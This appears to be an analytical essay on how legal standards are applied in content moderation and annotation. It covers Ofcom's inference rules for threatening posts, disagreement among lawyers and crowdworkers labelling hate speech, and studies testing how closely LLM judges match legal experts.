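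| Legal condition | What the moderator relies on | May wrongly flag | May wrongly clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone likely to be harassed or distressed could see it | A complaint about its effect, repetition, or hatred based on a protected characteristic | Posts that attract malicious complaints | Threats that nobody reports |
| The words don't stay between people inside dwellings | An assumption that they don't, because people read posts on phones when they are out | A private message between two people at home | None |
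| The poster was aware that it may be threatening | Most people would very obviously find it threatening, and it is somewhere with wide reach | People who misjudged how they would sound | Deliberate threats in small groups where everyone writes that way |
| The conduct was not reasonable | Common sense, with particular care over political and journalistic speech | People whose good reason lies outside the thread | People who pass off a personal threat as political |

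The third row changes the legal question most, because the moderator judges what most people would think instead of what this poster knew. The answers usually match, but someone writing in a second language may not realise how a phrase will sound. Reach is an even less direct sign of what the poster knew, because it concerns who can read the post. The reasoning may be that people who write only for like-minded users get little warning that others would feel threatened. But someone who threatens another member of such a group may know exactly how the words will read.

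For the Scottish offence, Ofcom goes further and lets the service infer the mental element solely from the post being likely to cause a reasonable person fear or alarm. This shortcut departs less from the Scottish offence than it would from an English one. Recklessness is enough for the Scottish offence, and Scots law usually judges recklessness by what a reasonable person would have realised, while English law usually requires that the actual defendant recognised the risk.

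One of the defences to section 5 has almost no effect in the rubric. It protects a user who had no reason to believe that anyone likely to be distressed could see the post. Ofcom expects this to come up mainly when a user appeals against a removal. But if the user learns from the removal that such a person could see the post, Ofcom considers that the content becomes illegal and the service should not restore it. A criminal court would presumably care more about what the user believed when posting.

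Ofcom gives no examples of posts that break section 5, because so much depends on context. That is understandable, but it leaves rubric writers without borderline cases to train annotators on, and two platforms could interpret "common sense" quite differently.

Some offences also require more evidence of a state of mind than others. If a threatening post is likely to stir up racial hatred, the service should infer the mental element. A poster who neither intended this nor realised that the post might be threatening has a defence, but the service should accept that defence only if there are positive grounds for it. For religious hatred, the poster must have intended to stir up hatred, and "clear words are needed". Since the racial offence covers Jews and Sikhs, a threatening post about Jews could meet the racial test when the same post about Muslims would fail the religious one. This difference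 comes from the offences themselves, and either post might still be illegal under the simpler offences on fear or distress.

### Does inference lead to the removal of lawful speech?

Because the threshold is below the criminal one, a service may have to remove a post whose author a jury would acquit. How often this happens depends on how common the offence is and how reliable the signs of it are. Suppose 1,000 posts contain threatening words, and 200 of the posters knew the words might be threatening, while the other 800 were joking or misjudged their tone. If Ofcom's signs of awareness are present in 80% of the first group's posts and 20% of the second's, a moderator who relies on them will remove 160 posts from each group, and half of the removals will be mistakes. If 800 posters had known and 200 had not, only about 6% of removals would be mistakes.

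The conventions of a service matter because the same signs could provide reasonable grounds in a forum known for intimidation but not in one for dark comedy. However, moderators need to consider those conventions only "where already identified".

Open Rights Group's guide to the Act, *Free expression online*, connects the Act's effect on moderation with a "knock-on effect on the rights and freedoms of Internet businesses and users". *Ofcom's illegal content judgements guidance* also includes human rights among the objections to Ofcom's draft. But others, including the complaint that the draft focused too much on identifying criminal conduct and the view that a regulatory regime should use a civil standard of proof, point towards more removals.

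Ofcom's consultation statement, *Volume 3 transparency trust and other guidance*, presents the guidance as a way to help providers understand what illegal content is and what information to consider. In the guidance itself, Ofcom addresses the risk to lawful speech more directly. It accepts that moderators can't always be right and wants services to give trained, "culturally aware" moderators the power to make sensible judgments. Moderators must allow for humour, including humour in poor taste, and services must have particular regard to freedom of expression. Ofcom also points out that it cannot change the mental elements, which are part of UK law, and that a finding of illegal content has no criminal consequences for the user.

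The point about criminal consequences doesn't answer the objection, since the user still loses a lawful post. The advice on context is a better answer, but it helps only when the context is available. A service can also avoid judging whether posts are illegal. If its own terms ban more than the law does and it applies them properly, Ofcom treats its takedown duty as fulfilled. For a company that finds intent hard to judge, a broad ban on threatening language may be the cheapest option, and it would then remove lawful posts without anyone having judged them illegal.

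Posts about self-harm are particularly difficult. Ofcom acknowledges in its June 2026 statement that most of them don't amount to the offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm. Some people who post them intend to harm others, but some want to find support, describe their own experience or help someone. A rubric that inferred intent from a post's likely effect on readers would often treat both groups alike.

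### Absent, inferred or undecidable

When the text does not show an element, a rubric can presume it absent, infer it from signs, or let the grader label the item undecidable. The table applies each approach to the 1,000 threatening posts, 200 of them by people who knew how their words might sound. For the third approach, suppose graders decide only when the evidence seems strong and label the rest undecidable. Suppose also that they flag half of the 200 and clear 5%, and that they clear half of the other 800 and flag 5%.

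| Approach to awareness | Correctly flagged | False positives | False negatives | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presume it absent | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Infer it from signs | 160 | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Allow "undecidable" | 100 | 40 | 10 | 450 |

Presuming the mental element absent protects every lawful poster but makes the rubric useless for this offence. Presuming a defence absent produces false positives but no false negatives. Either presumption is reasonable when it is nearly always right. For example, asking people to fund terrorism is lawful if the police have expressly authorised it, and Ofcom advises services to assume they have not unless a reliable police report shows otherwise. Few fundraisers will have that defence. Irony is much more common, so Zufall and colleagues' rule of resolving doubts about it in the writer's favour will be wrong more often, clearing posts that a court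 would punish.

Inferring the element from signs produces both false positives and false negatives, and their balance varies by forum. It also affects estimates of how much content is illegal. In the example, 32% of the posts are flagged as illegal, when the true figure is 20%.

The "undecidable" label reduces both kinds of error among the posts that graders decide, but a platform must still decide whether to remove the other 450. Leaving them all up adds 90 false negatives, and removing them all adds 360 false positives. A research team can leave them undecided and report that between 14% and 59% of the posts are illegal. That range is wide, but dropping the undecided posts and reporting 25% could mislead readers, since posts with little context may differ from the rest.

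Graders could also overuse the label to avoid hard decisions. A team can limit this by asking graders to mark conduct, mental element and defences separately as shown, contradicted or not shown. A service bound by section 192 can then use a fixed rule to convert "not shown" into the yes or no it must give, and researchers can count how many labels depended on that rule.

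## How far do lawyers agree with each other and with annotators who are not lawyers?

The lawyers and law students who supply reference labels don't always agree with each other. In the German feasibility study, three prosecutors judging invented posts under one familiar offence reached a kappa of 0.79. Most other legally trained groups have agreed less, and one group's agreement was little better than chance.

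### One hundred tweets under three laws

In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three experts whether each of 100 tweets was prosecutable under the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the UK. The tweets targeted immigrants or women, and crowdworkers on an earlier project had labelled them all as hateful. The experts spent about three hours studying the laws in English and about seven hours judging the tweets. They had to look up further legislation, slang, abbreviations and hashtags.

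| Law | Average kappa | All three say prosecutable | Two do | One does | None do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| UK | 0.43 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

Under Greek law, at least one expert considered 52 of the tweets prosecutable, but all three agreed on only four.

The experts answered "prosecutable" 76 times out of 300 under each of the Greek and Italian laws, but they agreed much less about which tweets the Greek law covers. The same people judged the same tweets, so obscure slang or general carelessness can't easily explain the difference. It more likely comes from the Greek law itself, its translation or how well the experts knew it. Korre and colleagues note that the Italian law does not cover gender. The experts could therefore rule out many tweets about women under Italian law without deciding how serious they were.

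The experts' training differed too. One was a doctoral candidate in criminal law, one was a master's student in criminology, and one had a master's degree in European law. The criminologist and the European lawyer agreed most, with kappas of 0.59 for Italian law and 0.61 for UK law. The criminal lawyer's kappas with the other two were only 0.30 to 0.39 for those laws. A majority vote would therefore tend to overrule the only specialist in criminal law.

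One of the disputed tweets read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought the wording didn't necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered the tweet's timing, the political climate and the implied reference to a wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. All three may have interpreted the law the same way and disagreed only about which facts they could use. Korre and colleagues conclude that a guideline should specify whether annotators may use such background. Telling annotators to ignore it would probably raise agreement but might make the labels less valid, because a court could well consider it.

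Much of the other disagreement was about whether a tweet could incite violence, which Korre and colleagues describe as the main criterion for liability. That criterion is narrower than UK law, where stirring up racial hatred can be an offence without any call for violence. An expert who required incitement to violence under all three laws would clear some tweets that an expert who read the UK offences more closely would flag.

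### Why some legal teams agree more than others

In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), ten law students judged whether online posts met any of eleven definitions of hate speech: two offences in Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial and territorial human rights codes, and the policies of five social media platforms. At least three students labelled each post, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.623.

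The students had more help than Korre's experts. They had a document of definitions with relevant examples or case law, a law professor supervised the project, and they could answer "unclear". It was also easier for them to agree, because two students who both answered "violates" counted as agreeing even if one was thinking of a criminal offence and the other of TikTok's rules. Most of the posts were news-site comments that an earlier project had scored as toxic, which can mean merely rude. Korre and colleagues used only tweets that crowdworkers had already called hateful, so their experts had fewer easy cases.

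Agreement is lowest on a task about insurance. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students compared passages from Quebec insurance forms with simplified versions written by GPT-4. They scored from 1 to 10 how well each simplified version conveyed the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. Small changes in wording can matter, since replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" would bring in bicycles under Quebec's definitions.

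Alpha for these scores was 0.10. The same students reached 0.55 when they sorted the passages into 18 types of clause, such as exclusions. The scoring method may have widened their differences. Each student chose a bracket (7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, 1 for off-track), then subtracted a point from the top of the bracket for each error. If one student considered a passage accurate with one omission and another considered it off-track, their scores would be 9 and 1.

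Three of the students tended to give similar scores and more tens, while the other two gave the lowest score more often. This consistent pattern suggests that they applied different standards rather than making random mistakes. The students gave the same score only 26% of the time, but that figure counts a 9 and a 10 as a disagreement. If the alpha also ignores the size of the difference, it may exaggerate how much they disagreed. The students also saw each passage without the rest of the contract. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that the students may have used their own expertise to infer the missing context and case law, and each could have inferred something different.

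A better guideline can improve agreement. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, four law students labelled paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions as "formal" reasoning (applying rules mechanically), "grand" reasoning (also considering social and economic consequences), or neither. After four weeks the team added a chart that broke the labelling decision into a series of questions, and agreement rose. The chart may not explain all of the increase, because the students were also discussing their disagreements and revising the codebook. After weeks of this work, alpha was still only 0.63.

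Annotators may also agree more when they see more of the text. In Koref and colleagues' Czech project on judicial formalism, annotators had a kappa of 0.65 on whether a whole decision was formalistic. They agreed less on whether a paragraph contained an argument from the wording of a statute, with an alpha of 0.54 in one part of the data and 0.28 in the other, even though reliance on wording is central to formalism. For the first question they weighed the whole decision, so an annotator could overlook one argument and still reach the same answer as a colleague.

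| Study | Annotators | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| German feasibility study | 3 prosecutors | Is the post punishable under § 130? | kappa 0.79 |
| Koref and colleagues | Law students | Is the whole decision formalistic? | kappa 0.65 |
| *Modeling Legal Reasoning* | 4 law students | Which mode of reasoning does the paragraph use? | alpha 0.63 |
| Luo and colleagues | 10 law students | Does the post violate any of eleven definitions? | alpha 0.62 |
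| Korre and colleagues | 3 experts with different training | Is the tweet prosecutable under this country's law? | kappa 0.19 to 0.43 |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | 5 law students | How well does the simpler text keep the legal meaning? | alpha 0.10 |

These studies differ in their concepts, guidelines, context and annotators, so we can't tell from the ranking which matters most. Comparisons within one team are more informative, and the Czech annotators' very uneven agreement across types of argument suggests that the concept makes the biggest difference. The effect of training is harder to isolate because the prosecutors, who agreed best, were also the only group applying a single offence they knew from their work.

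### What non-lawyers flag and what they miss

Annotators without legal training seem to label too much speech as criminal. The clearest evidence comes from *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). Six public prosecutors who handle reported hate comments every day labelled 351 comments as legal or as one or more of three classes of offence: banned symbols and propaganda, incitement and other threats to public peace, and defamation and insult. The prosecutors then helped run a workshop that became the basis for a detailed guideline, which two groups of students and academic staff used to label another 839 comments.

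The team had picked 890 of the comments because they seemed likely to be criminal. Most of these came from two older datasets whose annotators had no legal background. A keyword search supplied 93 more, and GPT-3.5 wrote 125. The other 300 were hateful comments that the older annotators had considered legal. In the end, 648 comments received the label "legal". Even if all 300 of the supposedly legal comments were among them, at least 348 of the 890 suspected ones, or 39%, turned out to be legal too. (The paper gives a total of 1,090 comments, but both its sources and its label counts add up to 1,190.)

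This comparison is better at finding false alarms than misses, because most of the comments collected had already been labelled criminal. Some comments in any such sample won't be criminal, whoever labelled them first. The 300 supposedly legal comments could have revealed misses, but Kums and colleagues don't report how many of them turned out to be criminal.

Luo and colleagues drew small samples from four earlier datasets without picking only the positive cases, so errors in both directions could appear.

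| Earlier dataset | Posts | Hateful by the earlier labels | Violations according to the law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| HateXplain | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Implicit Hate Speech | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| CounterContext | 10 | 7 | 0 |

The total fell from 33 to 12, but for HateXplain it rose slightly. In one post whose label changed, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to someone "who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues consider this discrimination rather than hate speech, because they think the law requires a direct insult or dehumanisation. The earlier annotators' instructions often covered implied prejudice, which is a wider concept than the legal one, so their labels weren't necessarily careless. The mismatch is greater for the German tweets labelled as abuse or insult, of which about 1% were punishable as incitement.

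A comment's offensiveness can be a poor guide to whether it is criminal. According to Kums and colleagues, a comment telling foreigners, Turks and Muslims to get out is generally legal in Germany if it stands alone, and a Nazi-era slogan wishing death on communists can be legal without further context. But a comment saying that Muslims should be shot is incitement, and "Heil Hitler" is always an offence. An annotator who judged these comments by how hateful they sound would probably flag all four.

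Training seems to help non-lawyers agree with each other. Before discussion, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.608 in one of Kums's groups and 0.811 in the other. If these figures are in the same order as the groups' label counts, the comments probably explain more of the difference than the annotators do. The group with the higher kappa assigned 125 labels for banned symbols and 39 for the other two classes of offence, while the other group assigned 16 and 240. Annotators can recognise a banned slogan from the text alone, but incitement and insult often depend on context.

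Agreement within a group doesn't show that its members would agree with prosecutors. The groups didn't label the same comments as the prosecutors, so nobody can compare their answers directly. It is also unclear how well the prosecutors agreed with each other, because Kums and colleagues describe all six as unanimous but don't say whether they worked independently. If they did, their unanimity would be surprising, since the three prosecutors in the feasibility study disagreed on some posts.

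Non-lawyers made the opposite error when they looked for concepts in court decisions. In *Detecting Large Concept Extensions for Conceptual Analysis*, Chartrand, Cheung and Bouguessa (2017) asked crowdworkers and legal experts whether particular concepts were present in paragraphs from Quebec Court of Appeal decisions. A concept could be present without being named, as when a passage about imprisonment makes sense only to a reader who has the concept of a sentence for a crime.

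| | Experts: present | Experts: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers: present | 32 | 2 |
| Crowdworkers: absent | 24 | 4 |

Crowdworkers missed 24 of the 56 concepts that the experts found and added only two that the experts rejected. Agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, which is better suited than Cohen's kappa to data where one label is much more common. Kappa for the same labels would be about 0.09. The instructions may explain part of the disagreement, because Chartrand and colleagues told only the experts to mark a concept absent when it was definitely absent.

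The crowdworkers also relied more than the experts on words in the text. In an earlier step, both groups wrote down concepts they found in a paragraph. About 35% of the crowdworkers' one-word answers appeared in the paragraph, compared with 10% of the experts'. This could explain errors in both directions, because people who rely on the words in front of them will flag an abusive post that breaks no law and miss a legal concept that the text only implies. They may also miss incitement in polite language, though this would rarely show up in datasets built from toxic posts.

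### Can crowdworkers replace law students?

Even people with legal training can differ systematically from specialists. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowdworkers nine questions about companies' privacy policies. The three groups largely agreed on what some statements about collecting and deleting data meant, but they disagreed about data sharing. The experts disagreed among themselves and with both other groups. Law students are much cheaper than specialists and supplied the "expert" labels in several of the studies above, but this study suggests they aren't always a good substitute.

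Crowdworkers appear to do much better in a larger study of privacy policies. *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites’ Privacy Policies* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) compared ten crowdworkers per policy with five graduate students trained in law and public policy. Both groups answered nine questions about each of 26 policies, or 234 questions in all. When at least 80% of each group agreed on an answer, the two groups' answers matched 96% of the time.

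The 96% figure leaves out every question on which either group was too divided, so it doesn't mean that crowdworkers are 96% as good as law students. When the crowdworkers had to be unanimous, the two groups' answers matched on 42 of 43 questions, but more than 80% of the questions were left out. When only 70% of the crowdworkers had to agree, 151 questions remained and the answers matched on 132. Wilson and colleagues also combined "unclear" with "not addressed in the policy", because crowdworkers struggled to tell them apart.

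A team could use this result to save money by keeping the answers on which crowdworkers agree and sending the rest to lawyers. This is reasonable for checking whether a policy mentions health data. It is riskier for hate speech, where crowdworkers may share a mistaken idea of the law and agree on the wrong answer, so the team should also send lawyers a sample of the answers on which crowdworkers agree.

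### Noise or unsettled law?

Disagreement among lawyers can be noise, meaning that each item has a correct label and some annotators miss it because they are tired, misread the post or don't know the law well enough. In that case, combining their answers helps. If three lawyers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time. With five lawyers, this rises to about 94%.

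Disagreement can also be evidence that the law is unsettled. If competent lawyers read a statute differently and no court has chosen between the readings, there may not yet be a correct label. Asking more lawyers shows more precisely how the profession is divided, but it doesn't make the majority right. Korre and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that differing expert opinions can all be correct.

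Some of the evidence supports the first reading. Agreement on legal reasoning improved with practice and a clearer chart. Korre's experts had about three hours to learn the laws of three countries, so some of their disagreements were probably mistakes that a practising lawyer from the relevant country would have caught. The trained groups in Germany resolved most of their disagreements through discussion, though people can give way to a confident colleague without being persuaded.

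Other results are hard to explain as noise. Koref and colleagues rarely found clear mistakes when they reviewed disagreements, and even the privacy experts disagreed about data sharing. Reidenberg and colleagues attribute the experts' disagreement to ambiguous wording in the policies, and argue that policies that mislead the public could be legally unfair or deceptive. An adjudicator who settled every disagreement about those policies would have removed the evidence for this argument.

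A third possibility is that the annotators lack a fact. German annotators never agreed on a comment that praised someone for killing police officers and expressed hope for more such cases. They didn't know whether it referred to a recent crime, or whether the writer had made other statements that would reveal the intention behind it. Neither a vote nor a clearer statute would supply that information.

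### What this means for reference labels

The usual ways of combining annotations into a single label can all misrepresent what the annotators thought. Luo and colleagues use a majority vote to decide whether a post violates any definition, which they say simulates a court decision. But once a majority has found a violation, they attach a particular definition to the post if even one student chose it. A post could therefore be labeled as advocating genocide when only one student thought it did.

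Beauchemin and colleagues average the students' scores. If three students give a passage 9 and two give it 1, the average is 5.8, which falls in the "imprecise" bracket that none of them chose. Kums and colleagues exclude comments on which annotators still disagree after discussion. This keeps dubious labels out of the training data, but a classifier tested on the remaining comments is not tested on the hardest ones.

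Korre and colleagues instead label each tweet by its number of votes, with "not prosecutable" for none, "unlikely" for one, "likely" for two and "prosecutable" for three. This preserves more information, but three votes are too few to measure doubt reliably. If lawyers in general were evenly split on a tweet, three chosen at random would still be unanimous a quarter of the time. If 90% of lawyers considered a tweet prosecutable, at least one of the three would dissent 27% of the time. The vote count also doesn't show whether lawyers disagreed about the law, lacked a fact or made a mistake.

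Asking annotators to mark doubtful items doesn't replace a second opinion. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, annotators marked only 101 of 2,748 paragraphs (3.7%) as low confidence. With an alpha of 0.63 and the dataset's mix of labels, two annotators would disagree on roughly 18% of paragraphs. Most disagreements must therefore have involved annotators who felt reasonably sure. The team decided the low-confidence paragraphs by majority vote and kept only the resulting label in its training data.

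A sensible compromise is to let an adjudicator change a label only when they can identify the mistake, such as applying the Italian law to a tweet about women when that law doesn't cover gender. If the adjudicator merely prefers one reasonable interpretation over another, the item should keep the original votes. If a fact is missing, the label should record which one.

Disagreement also makes a classifier's score harder to interpret. Under UK law, pairs of Korre's experts agreed on 78% of the tweets on average. A classifier that matched one expert's answers 95% of the time might have learned that person's habits rather than the law. But a classifier that matched the experts 78% of the time wouldn't be impressive either, because one that called every tweet lawful would match the average expert 77% of the time. A more informative measure is the classifier's chance-corrected agreement with each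 expert, compared with the experts' agreement with each other.

Reporting scores separately for unanimous and disputed items also helps. A wrong answer on a unanimous item is much more likely to be a real error, whereas on a disputed item the classifier may only have sided with the minority. However, it is hard to find enough unanimous violations. With only four under Greek law, missing one tweet lowers the share of violations found by 25 percentage points. At the same rate, a team would need about 2,500 hateful tweets to find 100 violations on which all three experts agreed. Labeling that many would take each expert about 60 to 175 hours at the speed of Korre's experts, depending on how much time they saved by applying one law instead of three.

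## Can a language model apply a legal rubric as a lawyer would?

An LLM judge could label those 2,500 tweets for far less than three experts would cost. It is harder to say whether it would label them as a lawyer would, because "applying a legal rubric" can mean two different tasks. Suppose a car is subject to a registered mortgage, a later pledge and a repairer's lien for an unpaid bill, and someone asks who gets paid first. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this from Chinese law. In the first task, an expert writes the criterion "states that the lien has first priority", and the LLM only checks whether an answer contains that statement. In the second, the LLM gets the facts and the statute and works out who gets paid first.

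The first task mostly takes careful reading, while the second takes legal judgment, as does labelling a tweet as incitement or a reply as therapy. Breaking a legal question into smaller ones can turn part of the second task into the first. For example, deciding whether a post incites hatred takes judgment, but whether it refers to a religious group is close to a reading question. Most of the encouraging results for LLM judges come from the first task.

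### Checking an answer against a lawyer's criteria

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLM judges against lawyers before using one of them to grade answers to 413 questions on US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and, for each one, yes-or-no criteria that a correct answer must meet. In the test, three attorneys and the three models graded 45 answers to 15 of the questions, on 341 criteria in total. The attorneys' majority vote served as the reference label for each criterion. The table's last two columns show shares of all 341 criteria.

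| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| Attorneys | 83.4% | 0.644 | – | – |

All three judges appear to beat the attorneys, but it isn't clear what the attorneys' row measures. The paper's text describes it as the attorneys' agreement with their own majority, but the table caption describes it as agreement between pairs of attorneys. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, reads it the second way and says the attorneys' and judges' results are not directly comparable. A majority vote is less noisy than one person's answer, so a judge can match the majority more often than attorneys match each other without being a better grader.

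If the caption is right, the attorneys split two to one on about a quarter of the criteria. Each attorney would then match the majority, which includes their own vote, about 92% of the time, more often than any judge did. The best judges' average agreement with a single attorney could be anywhere from 79% to 87%, depending on how they graded the split criteria. The attorneys' 83% agreement with each other falls inside that range. If the text is right, the judges did slightly better than individual attorneys, even though the attorneys' own votes counted towards the majority. Either way, the judges agreed with the attorneys about as often as the attorneys agreed with each other, but we can't conclude that the judges were better.

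Drozdov and colleagues also made agreement more likely by keeping only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. A question such as whether a tweet goes beyond contempt might not have met that standard.

Agreement was lower in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which has 12,337 expert-written criteria for questions on Chinese law. Three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, matched an expert on 79% of the criteria, with an average kappa of 0.589. Because the judge was compared with individual experts, a lower figure than in the US test is to be expected. Nagl's table has no figure for how well the experts agreed with each other, so it's hard to say how much the judge could have improved.

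*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) does report how well lawyers agreed. In its dataset, LEGIT, a model extracts the issues and the court's conclusions from Korean judgments. Each issue then becomes two questions about an answer, whether it mentions the issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion. Two groups of licensed lawyers graded answers to 44 cases and reached an alpha of 0.87, which is higher agreement than in any of the groups that had to apply a legal concept themselves.

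The model judges varied much more. GPT and Gemini models reached alphas of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, Gemma-3-12B reached 0.53, and the smaller Gemma-3-4B reached only 0.20. So a model can fail at this task even when the rubric contains the court's own conclusions. All these figures may be somewhat inflated, because they measure agreement on a score out of ten, and five of those points depend on whether the answer predicted the court's order, which graders would rarely dispute.

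Lee and colleagues also found that the models agreed with each other more when they graded issue by issue than when they had the full judgment and gave each answer a single score from 0 to 10.

A language model can make serious grading mistakes even with a lawyer's criteria. Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board, in which a model grader received the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The grader gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The grader seems to have added up points for what each judgment included, whereas the examiners considered some errors bad enough to outweigh everything else.

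### How much of the law does the rubric supply?

A model can grade legal answers well without being able to write good ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the three judges in the US test, but when it answered the benchmark's questions itself, with tools for searching the web and case law, it was fully correct on only 20.8% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fully correct on 38.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, on 42.9%. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap with older models. The best scored 5.71 out of 10 on the Korean cases, although models of the same generation could grade other models' answers reasonably well.

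These questions are harder than deciding whether one definition applies. An answer had to meet every criterion, and a single invalid citation made it wrong. The low scores therefore don't directly measure how well a model decides whether a definition applies. But they show that a judge can recognise a correct statement of law that it wouldn't reliably have produced, presumably because the lawyer who wrote the criteria had already done the difficult part.

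Experiments with German law exams support this explanation. Nagl reports GPT-5's agreement with human graders as weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. On criminal-law scripts, agreement rose from 0.31 when the model had neither the sample solution nor the grading scheme to 0.60 when it had both. On public-law scripts, it rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution. However, there were only 71 criminal-law and 16 public-law scripts, and the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

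The review also cites a finding that language models judging without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the models can answer themselves. If that holds for legal definitions, a team that asks a model "Is this incitement?" needs to know how well it understands the law of incitement, which can't be inferred from its record of checking other people's criteria.

### Deciding whether a legal requirement is met

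*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of the second task. It compares models' and legal experts' judgments of whether an AI system complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies rarely publish the technical documents that would show this, so the team had GPT-4.1-mini invent AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. For each use, the model wrote excerpts of documentation on five articles of the Act, covering risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The team steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

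Six legal experts labelled the excerpts. They were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers who listed regulation among their specialisms, and they first attended a training session on the Act. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

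The experts' alpha was 0.651, just below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. On one excerpt about risk management for credit scoring, the three experts who scored it gave it 1, 5 and 5. Two of the six experts account for much of the disagreement. One had an average bias of 0.9 points towards non-compliance, and the other 0.6 points towards compliance. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept their scores in the analysis, which seems right. The two had different standards of strictness, but no court had yet interpreted the Act, so nobody could show that the other four had the correct standard.

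Ten models then scored the same excerpts using the text of the relevant article. The table compares each model with the median of the three experts. A positive average difference means the model was more lenient.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
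| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.15 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.11 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.26 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. That is impressive for a 2025 model, and all ten models are now old.

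These kappas can't be compared with the lower ones for the US criteria. With this weighting, an error of one point counts a sixteenth as much as an error of four, so a model that is often slightly wrong can still score well. The model was also compared with the median of three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's. A fairer test would be whether Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each expert as well as the other experts did.

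The excerpts may also have been easier than real documents. Before writing each one, GPT-4.1-mini received a short summary of how the system might breach the article, so it usually built the text around the violation. In a company's own documentation, the only sign of a violation might be an omission. The experts could also look things up, while the models had only the material in the prompt.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4 on real judgments and got a much less encouraging result. They gave it the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression, along with the relevant national law and a list of precedents, and asked whether the state had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It predicted the outcome correctly in 17 or 18 of 22 cases, depending on the prompt.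 The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well.

There were too few cases to show that GPT-5.4 had no ability to predict the outcomes. GPT-5.4 also lacked information that the Strasbourg judges had. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, about printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis because neither side disputed it. The prompt didn't include the parties' submissions, and GPT-5.4 leaned towards finding the restriction unlawful.

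Both results can be right, because the experts in Marino and colleagues' study read the same excerpts as the models and predicted what the law requires, whereas the Court decided after hearing the parties. A model can therefore match the experts' labels closely even when nobody knows how well those labels match court decisions.

### Which way does the judge err?

Two judges with the same overall agreement with experts can make opposite mistakes. On the AI Act excerpts, GPT-4o ranked the documents from least to most compliant about as well as GPT-5 did. But its scores were almost half a point too high on average, so a company using it to check its own documents would overestimate their compliance. The most lenient model, o3 mini, scored above the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and below them on 1.7%. Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its leniency but worsened every other measure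 of agreement.

Lee and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was more lenient than the lawyers. It often marked an answer as covering an issue or reaching the right conclusion when the lawyers did not, and it rarely made the opposite mistake. They attribute this to the model accepting similar legal concepts as matches for those in the rubric, when the lawyers treated them as different. This error matters a great deal for legal definitions, which often depend on distinctions like the one between contempt and incitement to hatred, or between a referral and a diagnosis.

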